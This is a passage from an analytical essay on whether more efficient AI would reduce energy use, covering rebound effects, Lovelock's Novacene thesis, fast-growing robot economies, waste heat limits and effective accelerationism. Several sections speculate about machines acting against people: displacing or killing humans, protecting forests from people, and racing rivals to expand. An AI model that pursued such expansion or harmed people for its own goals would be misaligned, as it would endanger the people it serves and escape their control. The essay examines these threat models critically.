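The record of data centres is hard to interpret. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites figures in which their workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20% to 70%, so the energy used per unit of work fell by roughly 60% to 70%. If lower cost had caused all of the growth in work, the elasticity would have been between 1.1 and 1.6. But people were also moving their shopping, films and office work online for other reasons.

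The recent figures for AI have the same problem. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If falling costs were the only cause, buyers would have ordered 15 times as many tasks in response, an elasticity of about 1.2. But the models also became more useful, and companies built data centres for demand they expected later, so total energy use can rise even if the rebound is small.

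Better evidence of rebound would show that cheaper computing caused people to do things they would not otherwise have done. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites an example from Meta, where engineers found that efficiency gains had encouraged "additional novel AI use cases" and that total electricity demand for AI kept rising. Demirer and colleagues also found that the average price paid per token had stayed about the same. Customers had evidently spent much of the saving on more capable models.

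AI can help find savings, as Gawdat would expect. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says the model helped cut its own serving costs by 20%. But OpenAI also says that meeting demand will take "both more compute and more productive compute". OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in predicting high demand, but it is also one of the companies that decide how many data centres to build.

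*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency reduces energy use only where people need a limited amount of computation. Translation is one such case, since nobody needs the same page translated over and over. But demand for models that reason at length may have no such limit, because more reasoning often has some chance of improving an answer.

Demand for labour may also be very hard to satisfy. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* examines whether efficiency could keep up if AI systems did a large share of the world's work. The round-the-clock agent from the earlier example uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year. A billion such agents would use 2,500 terawatt-hours, five times as much as all data centres used in 2025. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut that to 250 terawatt-hours, but if people then ran ten billion agents,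 the total would return to 2,500.

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) finds that AI's net effect on energy use differs between sectors. A factory that can already sell all it makes may expand when it becomes more efficient, but an office building doesn't need more heating just because heating has become cheaper.

### Lovelock's reason for peace

Lovelock bases his argument on the need to keep the Earth cool, not on efficiency. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and living things have helped to keep the planet cool, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air. In the Nautilus article, adapted from his book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicts that electronic beings, which he calls cyborgs, will need this cooling too. "Initially at least", he writes, they will need humans and the rest of the living world, so he expects no war between people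 and machines.

In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* (2019), Corey Powell asked Lovelock why cyborgs would cooperate. Lovelock answered that the Earth's properties limit them too, and that they would soon find working with people much better than war.

In *Novacene*, Lovelock says machines on Earth could tolerate temperatures up to about 50°C, because hotter oceans would make the planet too corrosive. That limit seems too low. Manufacturers commonly rate ordinary chips for surroundings of up to 70°C, and many of the chips in cars for up to 125°C. NASA researchers ran silicon carbide circuits for three weeks in a chamber that reproduced conditions on the surface of Venus, at about 460°C. Cooler air would still make data centres cheaper to run, but lower running costs would give machines a much weaker reason to protect living things than survival would.

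Machines could also cool the planet without relying on living things. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth by about half a degree for a year or more. A capable civilisation could do the same deliberately, though it would have to keep replacing the sulphur.

The machines could also move into space. Google announced a project in 2025 to study solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips. In space, a computer can lose heat only by radiating it away. A panel at 27°C radiates about 460 watts from each square metre of each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need roughly a square kilometre of panels. Such a data centre would be expensive today, but it would not require forests or plankton.

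The Sun is also brightening too slowly to give machines much reason to act, at about 1% every 100 million years. Lovelock told Powell that beings who think 10,000 times faster than people might not worry about a future that seemed unbelievably distant to them. If so, they would have little reason to keep the biosphere as insurance against a hotter Sun. Warming from greenhouse gases is more urgent, but people cause most of it.

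A bigger problem is that even if machines needed plants and algae, they might not need humans. A machine whose only goal was a cool planet might protect the forests from the people who burn them. Lovelock admits in Powell's interview that human mistakes are heating the planet.

Lovelock did not promise a lasting peace, either. Powell explains that the machines might later rebuild the planet in ways that suited them and killed people. In a review of *Novacene* for UnHerd, the science writer Tom Chivers says Lovelock expected that "organic Gaia will probably die" and that an electronic ecosystem would replace it. Chivers objects that machines as powerful as Lovelock's would not have to keep the Earth recognisable, and could remove the warm atmosphere or turn the whole planet into processors. He also complains that the book has no references for checking its claims.

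Machines depend on people to run the mines, power stations and chip factories that computers need. In the bargaining model, this dependence makes war more harmful to the machines, which leaves more room for a deal. The dependence would last only until robots could do the same work.

### An economy that doubles every year

Machines could also warm the Earth directly, because almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. How soon this would matter depends on how fast a machine-run economy could grow.

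Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, expects very fast growth and described how it might begin in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A company with superintelligent AI buys car factories and converts them to make robots, which need similar parts and materials, much as governments converted factories in wartime. At first, the AI hires unskilled people and directs their work through their phones. The robots they build then construct more factories, mines and machine tools to produce more robots.

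Kokotajlo thinks the upper limit on this economy's growth is a doubling every few weeks, or possibly every few hours. He argues that some living things already grow this fast, since grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours.

We can estimate when such growth would overheat the planet. The world uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year, an average of 19 terawatts (TW). Sunlight delivers about 340 watts to each square metre of the Earth, averaged over day and night and the whole globe. The planet reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the other 240 watts. That comes to about 120,000 TW over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres.

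One per cent of this is 1,200 TW, 60 times what people use now. That much extra heat from human or machine activity would have about 60% of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and would eventually warm the Earth by roughly 2°C. Energy use would have to double a little under six times to reach 1%, and a little over nine times to reach 10%.

| Energy use doubles every | Time to 1% of absorbed sunlight | Time to 10% |
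|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 24 weeks | 37 weeks |
| Year | 6 years | 9 years |
| 3 years (as solar power has recently) | 18 years | 28 years |
| Decade | 59 years | 92 years |
| 41 years (as world energy use did at its 2025 rate) | 240 years | 380 years |

The oceans would delay much of the warming by decades. An economy that doubled every year could therefore pass 10% before people felt most of the effects of reaching 1%.

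How much heat the machines add to the Earth depends on the source of their energy. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and satellites that beamed solar power to the ground would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. But supplying 1,200 TW with panels that convert 20% of the sunlight would take about 32 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa, so machines that avoided the heat problem in this way could still destroy a large part of the living world.

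Today, waste heat hardly matters for the global climate. It amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the warming effect of human activity, mostly from greenhouse gases, is roughly 70 times as large.

### Why growth might be slower

Kokotajlo's comparison with grass is weaker than it looks. Grass doubles quickly only until it fills the available space or runs short of water and nutrients. It also consists mainly of common elements from the air, water and soil, whereas robots need copper, pure silicon and precisely made parts from thousands of suppliers. Kokotajlo admits that producing enough robots would be a bigger bottleneck than teaching AI to control them.

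Energy limits how fast an economy can grow. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that ran on such panels and doubled every year would have to use about 70% of its energy output to make new panels, leaving the rest for robots, data centres and everything else. Better panels would lower this share, but doubling every few weeks would require panels that produced the energy used to make them within weeks.

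Energy use also doesn't have to grow as fast as the economy. Over the past 75 years, energy demand grew six-fold while the economy grew 14-fold. If a machine economy that doubled every year followed the same pattern, its energy use would double about every 18 months. It would then reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after almost nine years instead of six, a delay of less than three years from the usual gains in efficiency.

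These objections make a doubling time of weeks very hard to believe and a doubling time of one year doubtful. They are much weaker against a doubling time of ten years, which would still be fast enough to reach the limit within a human lifetime.

### Why competitors would expand early

A group of machines that prefers to grow slowly might still grow quickly to keep up with rivals. Suppose two rival groups start with one robot factory each, and one doubles its factories every year while the other doubles them every two years. After ten years, the first has 1,024 factories and the second has 32. If the factories can make weapons, the slower group may no longer be able to defend itself. Kokotajlo expects whoever first builds a robot economy to gain huge economic and military advantages, which would put every rival under pressure to hurry.

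The economist Robin Hanson studied an extreme form of this race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He imagined colonists who spread from star to star and choose how long to stay at each one, how many ships to send out and how fast to send them. Nothing can travel faster than light, so colonists who start late may never catch those in front. After many generations, the frontier belongs to the descendants of whoever put most into spreading quickly, even if most colonists would have preferred otherwise. Those at the frontier have little reason to save a star's resources for those who come later.

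This is the same kind of selection that could favour grasping AI agents in a market. Efficiency does not slow it, because a group that needs half as much energy to build a factory can use the energy it saves to build a second.

Hanson's model assumes that nobody can stop the fastest colonists, but somebody might be able to stop a similar race on Earth. Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making authority at the top a "singleton", and that authority could prevent such races. A single owner of the pond described earlier would leave 50 fish in it every night, because the owner would bear the whole loss from taking more.

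Gawdat also thinks AI will end up as "one brain" for the whole world, and this assumption supports his conclusion more than the minimum energy principle does. A single controller would not need to outgrow rivals, but it would still expand if its goals favoured expansion, and nobody could stop it.

Competitors could instead agree on limits they can enforce. Kokotajlo wants governments to develop ways to track AI chips and check what the chips are doing, so that the United States and China would not have to trust each other. A limit on energy use might be easier to check than a limit on AI research, since power stations and large factories are visible from space and give off heat. An energy limit would be harder to enforce among distant stars, where an order to stop could take years to arrive.

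If the world capped its total energy use, a tenfold gain in efficiency would allow ten times as much output without any extra energy, whatever the elasticity of demand. Clever machines would then be as useful as Gawdat hopes. He comes close to the idea of a limit when he tells Bartlett that AI leaders would not let people fly back and forth between London and California. Such a ban would save energy by reducing flights, even if planes were no more efficient than today's.

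### Those who want to use more energy

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, would welcome the growth. They want AI to advance as fast as possible. The movement's founders include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who at first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Supporters argue that life and intelligence arose because matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use energy. They want people to follow this tendency and build a civilisation that uses far more energy.

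Effective accelerationists also point out that people in countries that use more energy generally live longer, go hungry less and are better protected from heat, cold and floods. They argue that with abundant clean power, people could desalinate water, recycle almost anything and take carbon dioxide out of the air. They usually prefer many competing AI systems to a single controller, because they fear tyranny more than a race.

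Like Gawdat's critics, effective accelerationists expect smarter machines to use more energy in total, but they count this as progress. The practical argument is reasonable for people who have too little energy today. The argument from physics is much weaker, because natural processes that release energy quickly, such as forest fires, aren't necessarily good.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who supports the movement, proposes raising everyone's energy use to the American level and then multiplying it by 1,000. Americans use about 9,000 watts each, so for 8.2 billion people the target comes to over 70,000 TW, around 60% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Most of that activity would have to take place off the Earth.
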